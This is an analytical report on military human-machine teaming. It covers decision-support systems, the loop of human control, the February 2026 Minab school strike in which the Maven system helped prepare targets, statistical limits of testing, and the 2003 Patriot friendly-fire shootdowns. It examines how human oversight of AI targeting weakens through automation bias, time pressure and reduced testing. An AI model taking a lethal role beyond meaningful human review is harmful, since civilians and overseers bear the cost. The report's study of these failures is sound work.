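# Compatibility, pressure, and rights and responsibilities in military human-machine teams

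## What human-machine teaming is and why armed forces are adopting it

In human-machine teaming, people and partly autonomous machines depend on each other to do a shared military task. Examples include a fighter pilot directing several uncrewed aircraft and an intelligence analyst using software that picks out vehicles in hours of drone video. The United States, Britain, Australia and China have built military plans around the idea over the past decade. None has established how well people, machines and military command fit together, how the work affects the people doing it, or who may make decisions and who is responsible when a machine goes wrong.

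### The parts of a team

The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) divides a team into people, a machine, their interaction and an interface. The people give the machine its inputs, test it and use what it produces. The machine can be anything from an algorithm to a drone swarm, provided it has some latitude in how it reaches its results. The interaction is how the two work towards a mission, and most of the interaction the Atlantic Council has in mind is with software. The interface is the displays and controls they work through. It affects the operator's job, because an operator who sees only a box drawn around a target has to judge it differently from one who also sees how uncertain the software's classification is.

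Feedback distinguishes a human-machine team from a person using a tool. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a guide from a British and an American think tank, defines teaming as a loop between person and machine that changes the behaviour of both. In its example, operators send a drone into contested airspace under rules of engagement that limit what it does. The drone classifies targets without direct intervention, and its classifications change what the operators do next. An artillery gunner, by contrast, can predict what the gun will do unless it malfunctions, and the gun produces no behaviour or information of its own that the gunner has to take into account.

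By the same test, pure remote control is tool use at a distance, because the pilot commands every movement and looks at raw video. Full autonomy also falls outside the definition, because people design and start the system and then play no further part. A team can still contain autonomous components. Kaushal and colleagues argue that cutting one link between a person and a machine moves the boundary inside the team without ending it as a team.

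Some researchers think the word "team" is used too loosely. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Swiss defence procurement agency, say the field is in a "deep definitional crisis". They reserve the term for arrangements with two-way communication, roles that shift during the task, trust, and shared mental models, meaning each side has a working understanding of what the other will do. By that standard, a drone that uses image recognition to find artillery targets is an advanced tool, although it fits the British defence ministry's description of teaming. They consider the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a crewed fighter, closer to a team but still not one.

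In an interview, a human-factors expert saw little use in holding machines to the sociological standards for human groups. That seems right for engineering but less so for training, since a soldier who hears "teammate" may expect the machine to speak up when the plan stops making sense. Armed forces use the term more loosely, and the problems below arise whether or not the machine qualifies as a teammate.

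### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends, but leaves the formal decision to a person. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, distinguishes systems that describe a situation, systems that predict what will happen, and systems that advise on a course of action. Ukrainian forces use language software to translate and analyse intercepted Russian communications. The American Maven system flags objects of interest in surveillance imagery.

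An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action.

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding and striking, and three phrases describe where a person stands in relation to it:

- **In the loop**, a person must approve each action. Crews usually operate loitering munitions this way. These are drones that circle an area until a target appears and then dive on it.
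- **On the loop**, a person supervises and can override. An air-defence battery in automatic mode fires at incoming missiles unless its operator stops it, and the operator may have only seconds to do so.
- **Out of the loop**, a person does neither. Bode cites reports that Ukrainian forces have used loitering munitions that release force without human approval in the last stage of flight.

Loitering munitions appear twice in that list because their position depends on both the hardware and how a crew uses it. The Ukrainian case is also less clear than it looks, because if a person picked the target before the final dive, the weapon only completed that person's attack.

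A decision-support system always leaves a human in the loop on paper, but this does not guarantee that person much control. Bode argues that a person who approves strikes at the end of a long chain of processing may be "ornamental", because earlier choices about data and design have already shaped what that person sees.

### From the third offset to the "AI-first" force

American planners use "offset" to mean an attempt to counter an opponent's strength with better technology. The first offset relied on nuclear weapons. According to Air University's *Accelerating Decision Making Through Human Machine Teaming*, the second relied on precision-guided munitions, stealth aircraft and long-range radar-guided missiles. In the mid-2010s Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, proposed a third, aimed at Russia and China and centred on human-machine teaming. War on the Rocks' *Man, the Machine,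 and War* describes his plan as a "centaur" approach, chess players' term for a human and a computer playing as one side.

Britain followed in 2018 with a Ministry of Defence concept note that placed the integration of people, AI and robotics "at the core of future military advantage". Its rule for dividing work was to give people and machines the tasks each does best. Bode objects that this approach treats strengths as fixed. When a machine takes over a task, the person acquires a new one, typically watching the machine, which people do badly for long stretches.

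Australia's army research centre published *From Tools to Teammates*, a study on the future of command and control, in 2021. By 2023 Australia, Britain, China, Russia, Turkey and India all had loyal wingman programmes.

Chinese military writers discuss human-machine teaming as part of "intelligentized" warfare, which they expect to follow mechanized warfare and network-based "informatized" warfare. Their early thinking drew on close study of the American third offset, according to The Strategy Bridge's *数字化* ("digitization"). Pollpeter and Kerrigan read 52 Chinese articles from 2017 to 2020 for *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) by the American research organisation CNA. They found human-machine teaming in 34 of the articles. Most of the writers wanted people to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, with looser control over machines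 in tactical fighting. A minority expected war to become too fast and complicated for people, who would end up supporting the machines' decisions.

The disagreement has continued. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviews about 370 articles on military theory that the PLA's official newspaper printed in 2023, 132 of them on military AI. Some writers forecast a progression from AI that improves a commander's decisions, through AI that drafts whole operational plans, to AI that dominates decisions in battle. Others warned of weapons slipping out of control and of crises that escalate faster than political leaders can follow. Around New Year 2025, the same newspaper recommended that commanders plan and AI execute under human oversight, as reported in Millennium Post's *‘AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield’* (2025). All of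 this is evidence of what officers argue about but only weak evidence of what the PLA has fielded, and CNA cautions that the writers' opinions may not match the technology.

The newest American text contains almost no argument about the human role. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, and ordered the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. One project, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any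 requirement not set by statute. Hegseth also lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers".

He also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The six-page memorandum does not use the phrase "human-machine teaming" or specify which decisions a person must keep, though a separate document covers American policy on human judgment in weapon systems. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* still uses the older language of teaming, and sets out a vision of "decision superiority" through teaming that augments its personnel. Both texts promise faster decisions, but the Air Force's also describes people as part of the means of achieving them.

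### The military case

Armed forces are adopting human-machine teaming partly because equipment losses can be high and personnel are scarce. Rickli and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that Ukraine was losing over 10,000 drones a month. No army can replace crewed jets or tanks at anything like that rate, so planners want large numbers of machines cheap enough to lose, although the Atlantic Council puts the usual price of reusable aircraft in this class at $2 million to $20 million. Japan and Britain both struggle to recruit and keep personnel, and Kaushal and colleagues expect that automating staff work would let smaller headquarters control more forces.

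Armed forces also adopt human-machine teams for speed. Sensors now collect far more data than analysts can review, and software can cut some analysis from days to hours. If an opponent already uses such software, a force that still sorts its images by hand will often find that a target has moved by the time it is identified.

Reducing the risk to soldiers is the easiest reason to accept. A robot can approach a bomb in place of a soldier, and an uncrewed aircraft can scout heavily defended airspace without risking a crew. But the argument is stronger for single missions than for whole wars. Kaushal and colleagues point out that machines need repair and supply, so fewer operators may not mean a smaller army. They add that an enemy who cannot beat the machines has reason to attack the people behind them, and give the example of the Iraqi missile that hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia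 in 1991. A side that breaks through its opponent's machines may then attack soldiers and civilians too.

Rickli and colleagues give two reasons why armies want teams instead of machines alone. Many people reject the idea of machines that kill without human involvement, and AI systems remain brittle, in that they fail in surprising ways and an enemy can deceive them. People stay in the team partly to catch the machine's mistakes, so it matters whether they can.

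### Three unsettled problems

Compatibility is the fit between what a machine does and what its operators, commanders and units expect and can work with. Operators who trust a system too little don't use it, and those who trust it too much rely on it where it fails. Units that adopt new systems at different rates hinder each other. If the 30-day target holds, a crew may have its AI model replaced soon after learning how it behaves. *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*, from the US Army's personnel staff (HQDA G-1) and JSOU, still treats how to redesign leader training for such teams as an open question.

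Pressure on personnel comes partly from the speed that makes teaming attractive. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, observes that military institutions require layers of review and authorisation before using a destructive capability, and that delay and limited human attention restrain the use of force. Faster software shortens the delay, but the commander must still judge whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate, with less time per decision and more decisions to make. Stress also strengthens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that should raise doubt. Some of the people involved will be troubled by the results for years, whether or not they had any real chance to prevent them.

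The third problem is who holds which rights and responsibilities. "Rights" here covers both decision rights and entitlements. A decision right is the recognised authority to approve, refuse, override or stop an action. An entitlement is something a member of the forces can claim from others, such as training, information or redress. One operator may have the authority to abort a strike but not be entitled to know how often the targeting software errs, while another may know its error rates but have no authority to stop it. Either could be blamed for a bad strike, which is hard to call fair if they lacked the power to prevent the harm or the knowledge to foresee it.

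### Why unknown failures make all three harder

A failure mode is a specific way that a machine, or the team around it, goes wrong. Suppose an image classifier mistakes snow-covered buses for missile launchers, and its engineers know this. The crew can practise on winter images, and the commander can allow extra time for checks when it snows. The supplier has a duty to warn the operator, who has a right to that warning. An operator who ignores it can reasonably be held responsible for what follows.

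Now suppose nobody knows that the classifier is about to start failing. The crew has used it all summer and has come to trust it because of its good record. When two hundred recommendations arrive in a shift, the crew can't tell which three need another minute of checking. The operator has the right to refuse a recommendation but has no reason to do so. After the strike, investigators can identify who pressed the button, but they can't find anyone who had a warning and failed to pass it on.

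With enough testing, armies can move failures from the second kind of case to the first. Chinese defence experts worry that their own army tests too little, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET. In 2024 Rickli and colleagues wrote that armed forces have little incentive to field weapons whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. Hegseth's memorandum has since given American commanders such an incentive by setting deployment deadlines and monthly measures of speed.

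## What is known about the Minab school strike of February 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. American forces were attacking a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) on the same block. Their planners had prepared the day's targets with the Maven Smart System, a much expanded version of the image-analysis software described earlier. People reviewed the target before and after it passed through Maven, but none of them stopped the strike.

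The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings, so the public account of its inquiry comes from officials who refused to be named. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account. It draws on people directly involved in the inquiry and more than two dozen others. CNN published a separate account in July, based on three unnamed sources. Most other coverage repeats one of these two reports, so agreement between articles is often not independent confirmation. The satellite images and the school's website, which anyone can check, are good evidence of what the building was, but they provide little evidence of what happened inside US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the campaign.

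### From compound to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the IRGC base as a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which summarises CNN's report. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and social media accounts, and it appeared in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

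Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile site (Iran International, *CENTCOM chief says Iran school was on active missile site*, 2026). That may be a fair description of the block, but it does not explain how a walled-off building with a playground ended up on a target list.

At least one American analyst had noticed the change. In 2019 the analyst logged remarks about the site in a digital tool that was not connected to the main intelligence database, which targeting staff use. CNN's sources say the information never reached commanders.

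### From an old record to a first-day target

The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the Pentagon's database of potential targets, which existed in two versions at the start of the war. The older version, the Modernized Integrated Database, dates from the 1980s and depends largely on analysts typing in entries. Its AI-powered replacement, MARS, came into operational use only in 2026, years behind schedule, and the authoritative records were still in the old system.

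Specialists designate a building as a target years in advance, under layers of oversight. *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a Guardian article reprinted by Reader Supported News, cites an official who said that the entry may then go unreviewed until someone considers a strike. The checks made just before the war were therefore very important.

Analysts made those checks in a hurry after President Trump decided to attack. They had to update the records of thousands of sites, and they began with mobile targets and those most dangerous to American forces. Fixed sites ranked lower because they do not move, according to Sofokleous10.gr's *CNN* (2026), a Greek version of the CNN report. But a building's use can change, so its record can become outdated even if the location is still correct. When the strikes began, many records were more than ten years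 old, including the one for the IRGC facility beside the school.

According to CNN's sources, both databases marked the Iranian records as needing fresh checks before use, and a senior officer had to approve any marked site before it could be added to the strike list. Senior commanders approved some marked sites anyway. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason, and one said the Pentagon was pressing everybody to move faster.

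The Minab entry, still classified as an IRGC facility, then went into Maven with other potential targets and emerged among those recommended for the first day. Centcom officers created the coordinates from the outdated data, according to press accounts of the preliminary findings, cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 90 seconds. The New Indian Express, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the collapse of diplomatic talks had left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets.

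The first strikes in the area came at about 10:45 on a Saturday, the start of Iran's working week. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes satellite images showing at least six precise hits inside the naval compound and another on the school. The officials Bloomberg cites and the United Nations mission that later examined the strike both say two cruise missiles hit the school.

### The death toll

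Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, also lists at least 95 wounded. Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*, a Vietnamese news report, gives the local prosecutor's figures, which the UN mission cited. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the mission's own figures.

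| Who counted | Killed | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Straight Arrow News |
| Iranian authorities, March | at least 175 | no figure | Human Rights Watch |
| Minab prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils | Báo Gia Lai |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 | Straight Arrow News |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 | EconoTimes |
| Airwars, October | at least 157 | "vast majority" | Airwars |

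State media report that 168 children died, while Military Times reports at least 168 deaths in total, so one figure may be a garbled copy of the other. Most later counts are 156 or 157, which makes that range more likely, though the prosecutor's and Amnesty's identical figures may share a source.

### What Maven does and where people came in

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, makes Maven. The software combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite imagery, radar and intelligence reports, in one display. Planners can use it to draw up a list of targets from the database, sort the list by distance or by the likelihood of destroying each target, choose weapons and prepare the strike. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. People involved in the inquiry said that before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

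Maven is a decision-support system as this report uses the term. Cooper says people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, and Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Centcom, said in October that in his own assessment, too, a person had made the final decision.

It is less clear how much of the target selection the AI inside Maven did. Albergotti describes Claude, Anthropic's language model, as scanning and summarising documents for the system. Military Times reports that it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications, and The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these accounts establishes how the school got onto the target list. A planner may have filtered the database for IRGC naval sites, or a model may have ranked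 the school's entry highly. An engineer would want to know which happened, because each would need a different fix.

Military Times also cites Pentagon figures from 2024, according to which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures have little bearing on Minab because they measure object recognition in images, and the mistaken label at Minab came from a record that people had made.

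American doctrine involves several groups of people in a strike. Intelligence analysts and imagery specialists establish what a site is, and "targeteers" match it to the aims of the operation and to a weapon. Lawyers, commanders and launch crews follow. The Maven software is now used between the early intelligence work and the later reviews.

Former officials told Albergotti that reviewers normally recheck each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone requested that comparison for Minab. A reviewer who saw a recent image and an IRGC label, with no older image beside it, would have had little reason to request one. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the label stayed high at every stage involving people. If all the reviewers relied on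 the same record, having more of them did not provide an independent check.

### The missing civilian-harm review

After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration built up civilian-harm teams in the Pentagon. These teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who will be there and propose less dangerous ways to attack it. About 200 people once did this work, according to ProPublica's reporting in Straight Arrow News.

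Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff by roughly 90 per cent before the war, to fewer than 20 across several teams. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, although officials later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign.

No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials involved in the inquiry blame the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. The decision alone could have been enough, since even a full team would not have seen the site if planners had left the team out. The review was not mandatory, though it had become routine.

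Mapping the civilians around the base might have saved the school, but this is uncertain, and Bloomberg's account does not settle it. Someone doing that work could well have found the school, which had a website. But ten people checking more than 1,000 targets would have had over 100 each and only days to check them.

### Who or what failed

Officials told Bloomberg of an accumulation of small errors. One was that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. This overreliance resembles automation bias. Bloomberg's account does not make clear why they expected the AI to flag such problems.

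According to the Los Angeles Times, a Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is "not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts partly supported this, saying that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data that goes into Maven, but that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms.

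After the strike, Palantir built functions into Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. These functions have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. The check that some Centcom staff thought they had was therefore technically possible, though this does not show that Palantir had promised it before February.

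The former officials who spoke to Albergotti in March blamed human analysts, who they said overlooked changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to record it. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have prevented it. His argument is plausible about how the mistake originated, but he published it about six months before officials described the inquiry's findings on Maven, and it doesn't address how staff act once they believe software is checking the data for them. People may have created the false record and then relied on Maven to catch it.

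The Bloomberg and CNN accounts are harder to reconcile. Officials told Bloomberg that staff expected Maven to warn them about old data. CNN's sources say that the databases did flag old data and that commanders overrode the warnings. CNN does not name Maven, and neither account establishes whether the database warnings appeared on Maven's screens. If they did, later reviewers could see that the record was doubtful. Otherwise, one officer's approval may have made a doubtful record look sound to everyone who saw it afterward. In either case, the warnings were about the age of the data and did not identify the building as a school.

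In September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, as the law of war requires, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. That standard of proof is lower than the one required for a criminal conviction.

Press accounts of the mission's 18-page report differ on which crime it describes. EconoTimes quotes "directing an attack at a civilian object". Hindustan Times quotes "launching indiscriminate attacks", in a passage that also covers a separate strike on the town of Lamerd. The report is not binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

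### The unpublished inquiry

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that the first two stages of the standard damage assessment also indicated US responsibility within a week. In the third stage, analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but as of early July nobody had ordered it. Cohen's sources call that unprecedented for a strike of this prominence. A US official told him that the separate inquiry was meant to replace it.

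A general from outside Centcom led that inquiry and submitted an initial report in April. Centcom has held it since. The official attributes the delay to failures that went back years and involved many layers, which required more study. Cohen's sources suspect damage control, and say that Centcom has let only a handful of officers see what the service members involved told investigators. That restriction would keep the lessons from commanders who might have to order further strikes. Trump said in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

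On 15 October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. As of 23 October, according to EconoTimes, the Pentagon had not announced a release date. No news of a release had emerged by early December.

### Facts that bear on compatibility, pressure and responsibility

Three points bear on compatibility. The 2019 note was in an unconnected tool, some Centcom staff believed Maven would flag stale records, and it is unclear whether the databases' warnings were visible in Maven.

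The facts about pressure are the few days available for more than 1,000 targets, the cut in the time needed to prepare lists from hours to minutes, and the commanders' reported reason for setting the warnings aside. No public account describes how the work affected the analysts, lawyers and launch crews.

The facts relevant to responsibility are the senior officers' approval of marked records, the division of duties in Palantir's contracts, and the decision to leave out the civilian-harm team. Karen Gibson, a retired general and former intelligence director at Centcom, said in March that responsibility for lethal strikes ultimately falls on a commander, never on a machine or a software engineer. The Pentagon has not publicly named anyone. VietNamNet's *Iran dọa săn lùng 2 sĩ quan Mỹ* reports that in November an Iranian embassy published the names and photographs of two officers from the ship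 it says fired the missiles, and threatened to find them.

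## Why some failure modes stay unknown until use

At least one American analyst had noticed that the building in Minab had changed, but the people choosing targets had not. In other cases nobody knows of a fault at all, and the remedy is different. The image classifier that mistakes snow-covered buses for missile launchers could be in any of four states:

- **Documented:** the manual describes the error, and the crew has trained on winter images.
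- **Unshared:** the supplier's engineers saw the error in their own trials, but the crew never heard about it.
- **Findable:** nobody knows about the error, but an affordable test would reveal it. A few days of photographing buses in winter might be enough.
- **Hidden:** no available test would reveal the error. Perhaps it appears only when snow combines with a camouflage pattern that the enemy has yet to invent.

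A failure that someone knows about but hasn't shared is usually the easiest to deal with, because that person only has to tell others. Whether testing finds a failure depends partly on how large a test the budget allows. A test with 300 images will almost certainly miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 uses, but a test with 30,000 will probably catch it.

Some failures come from how a person and a machine interact, not from a fault in either. A person gives a sensible order, the software carries it out as designed, and the result is one nobody wanted. Testers who examined only the software would find nothing wrong, and neither would instructors who examined only the operator. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, trace many failures in medicine, journalism and defence to such interactions. They also argue that fixing one problem often creates another.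 For example, explanations meant to make an AI system easier to understand can overload its users, who then accept its output with less thought. Their framework synthesizes other people's research and still needs testing, but one of the Patriot cases below fits it closely.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers run a system n times and see no failures. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

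| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures in 1,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

A system that fails 1% of the time, or about 10 times in 1,000 uses, would get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. So 300 trials without a failure don't rule out a 1% failure rate, though the true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

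One failure in 300 trials raises the bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. If engineers then change the software to fix it, the earlier trials strictly apply only to the old version, and the count starts again. Hegseth's target of fielding new AI models within 30 days of release is therefore demanding. To reach a bound of 0.1% in that time, testers who began on release day would need 100 trials a day with no failures. That may be practical for software that labels images, but not for live missile firings. Simulation allows many more trials, but the bound then applies to the simulated world.

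### Why war does not resemble the trials

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Independence can fail during testing. If testers run 30 scenes ten times each, they have 300 results but perhaps only 30 independent trials, so the bound is closer to 10% than to 1%.

Making the tests resemble actual use is harder, because nobody knows where the next war will be or what it will look like. Suppose the classifier passes 300 trials, all in summer, but one in ten wartime uses takes place in snow, where it is wrong 30% of the time. Its overall failure rate is then at least 3%, three times the 1% bound, even though the testers calculated that bound correctly.

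Testing can miss rare failures even when test conditions match those in use. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million trials without that failure. A large force can reach a million uses quickly if its sensors classify every object they detect. Failures may also cluster because every copy of a program has the same fault, so ten failures that planners expected to be spread over 1,000 uses could occur on one night.

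The assumption fails when an enemy tries to deceive the system, because the enemy doesn't choose inputs at random. If one paint pattern in a million fools the classifier, a random test will almost never include it. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every vehicle, making a very rare failure nearly certain without any change to the software. Testers can look for such tricks themselves, but they will find only the ones they think of.

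Software updates can also cause unknown failures. An update can fix one fault but introduce another, and can leave operators expecting the old behaviour.

Finally, two systems can each pass their own tests but fail when connected. Twenty systems on one network form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and few of these combinations will ever be tested individually. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), acknowledged in its report on fiscal 2025 that it has gaps to close in testing long-range, networked kill chains, and said it needs better open-air ranges to do so.

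### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. Its operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode but only on the loop in automatic mode. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. As the aircraft began its descent, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The Patriot crew saw a symbol showing such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no answer. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

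The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found a chain of causes:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The battery had also not loaded one of the two sets of IFF codes that could have identified the Tornado.
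- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. There was a procedure for flying without IFF, but the aircrew needed to know about the fault to use it.

Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory study, puts the time at less than ten seconds. A minute might have been enough to consult the neighbouring battery by radio, but ten seconds would barely have been enough to read the display.

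After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had units keep their launchers on standby. This allowed Patriot to stay in automatic mode without firing. Then radar interference produced a false track that the computer classified as a ballistic missile. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that the officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

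This was a failure of the team, since the order made sense to the officer who gave it and automatic mode did what its designers intended. The standby rule, a precaution against another shootdown like the Tornado's, had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered the recommendation unwarranted and a clear case of hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

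### What the official reviews found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft also made about 41,000 flights. Patriot's operating method was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

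The imbalance makes even a very accurate classifier dangerous. If Patriot had misclassified just one flight in 4,000 as a missile, it would have reported about ten false missiles along with the nine real ones. There were many more chances for error than that, because about 60 Patriot units could each observe the same aircraft. The board estimated that there were millions of possible observations, so that even very unlikely failures could kill friendly crews.

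The board also blamed poor links between Patriot and other air-defence systems, and an encrypted form of IFF that had performed very badly. Training exercises had exposed the IFF problem many times, and the board was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into a lasting fix. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had deteriorated.

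Most of these failures were not hidden:

- The encrypted IFF's poor performance was documented, but nobody had fixed it.
- Patriot's habit of misclassifying aircraft was largely unshared. Hawley found that a series of operational tests had revealed it, but that the results never reached operator training or procedures. The Army assumed that crews would compensate for the errors and never tested that assumption.
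- The missing cockpit warning was probably findable. The head of the RAF's Strike Command later recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a warning for every type of IFF failure.

The interference and the misunderstood order are the most likely examples of a failure that no reasonable test would have caught. An exercise with false tracks and launchers on standby might still have exposed the danger, but commanders had introduced the standby rule in the middle of a war.

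Some caution is needed because warnings are easier to pick out after an accident than before it. Hawley also has a personal stake, because he warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He claims only that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of error an automated system will produce much better than their number or timing. An army can use such predictions, for example by training crews for false tracks without knowing when one will appear.

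The Army changed its training, added more oversight of firing decisions, and developed a major software update to correct many of the problems of 2003. When soldiers tested the update in 2006, they shot down simulated friendly aircraft under conditions similar to those behind the 2003 mistakes. Army evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than the existing training standard prepared them for. But according to Hawley, the request to release the update mostly ignored these problems. In 2017 he wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

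### Testing in 2025 and 2026

DOT&E exists to check independently whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its staff. The civilian posts listed in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, add up to 89 before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Press accounts put the starting number at 126.

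The number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left oversight because they had finished testing or because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, not because of the staff cuts. GAO also found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle, sometimes in fields they did not know.

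Weapons on the fastest routes to the field get little of this scrutiny. By February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing 15 of about 110 programmes on one such route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E staff warned that the armed services could use rapid routes to avoid tests required by law. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". It identified no fielded weapon in which this had happened, but such a case would be harder to find with fewer people looking.

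In November 2025, Hegseth said he meant to accept more risk in buying weapons in order to reduce the risk in operations. That is reasonable when the alternative to an imperfect weapon is no weapon, and troops who wait years for a tested system also face danger. But his argument is strongest for faults that troops can notice and survive. If a classifier makes a rare error with high confidence, troops may neither notice the error nor survive it.

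KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials from ten of more than 300 military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which is partly good news because a team can document a risk it has found. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. This is more worrying, since monitoring in use is the main way to discover failures that no earlier test could show. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and a sample of ten can't establish how common the problem is.

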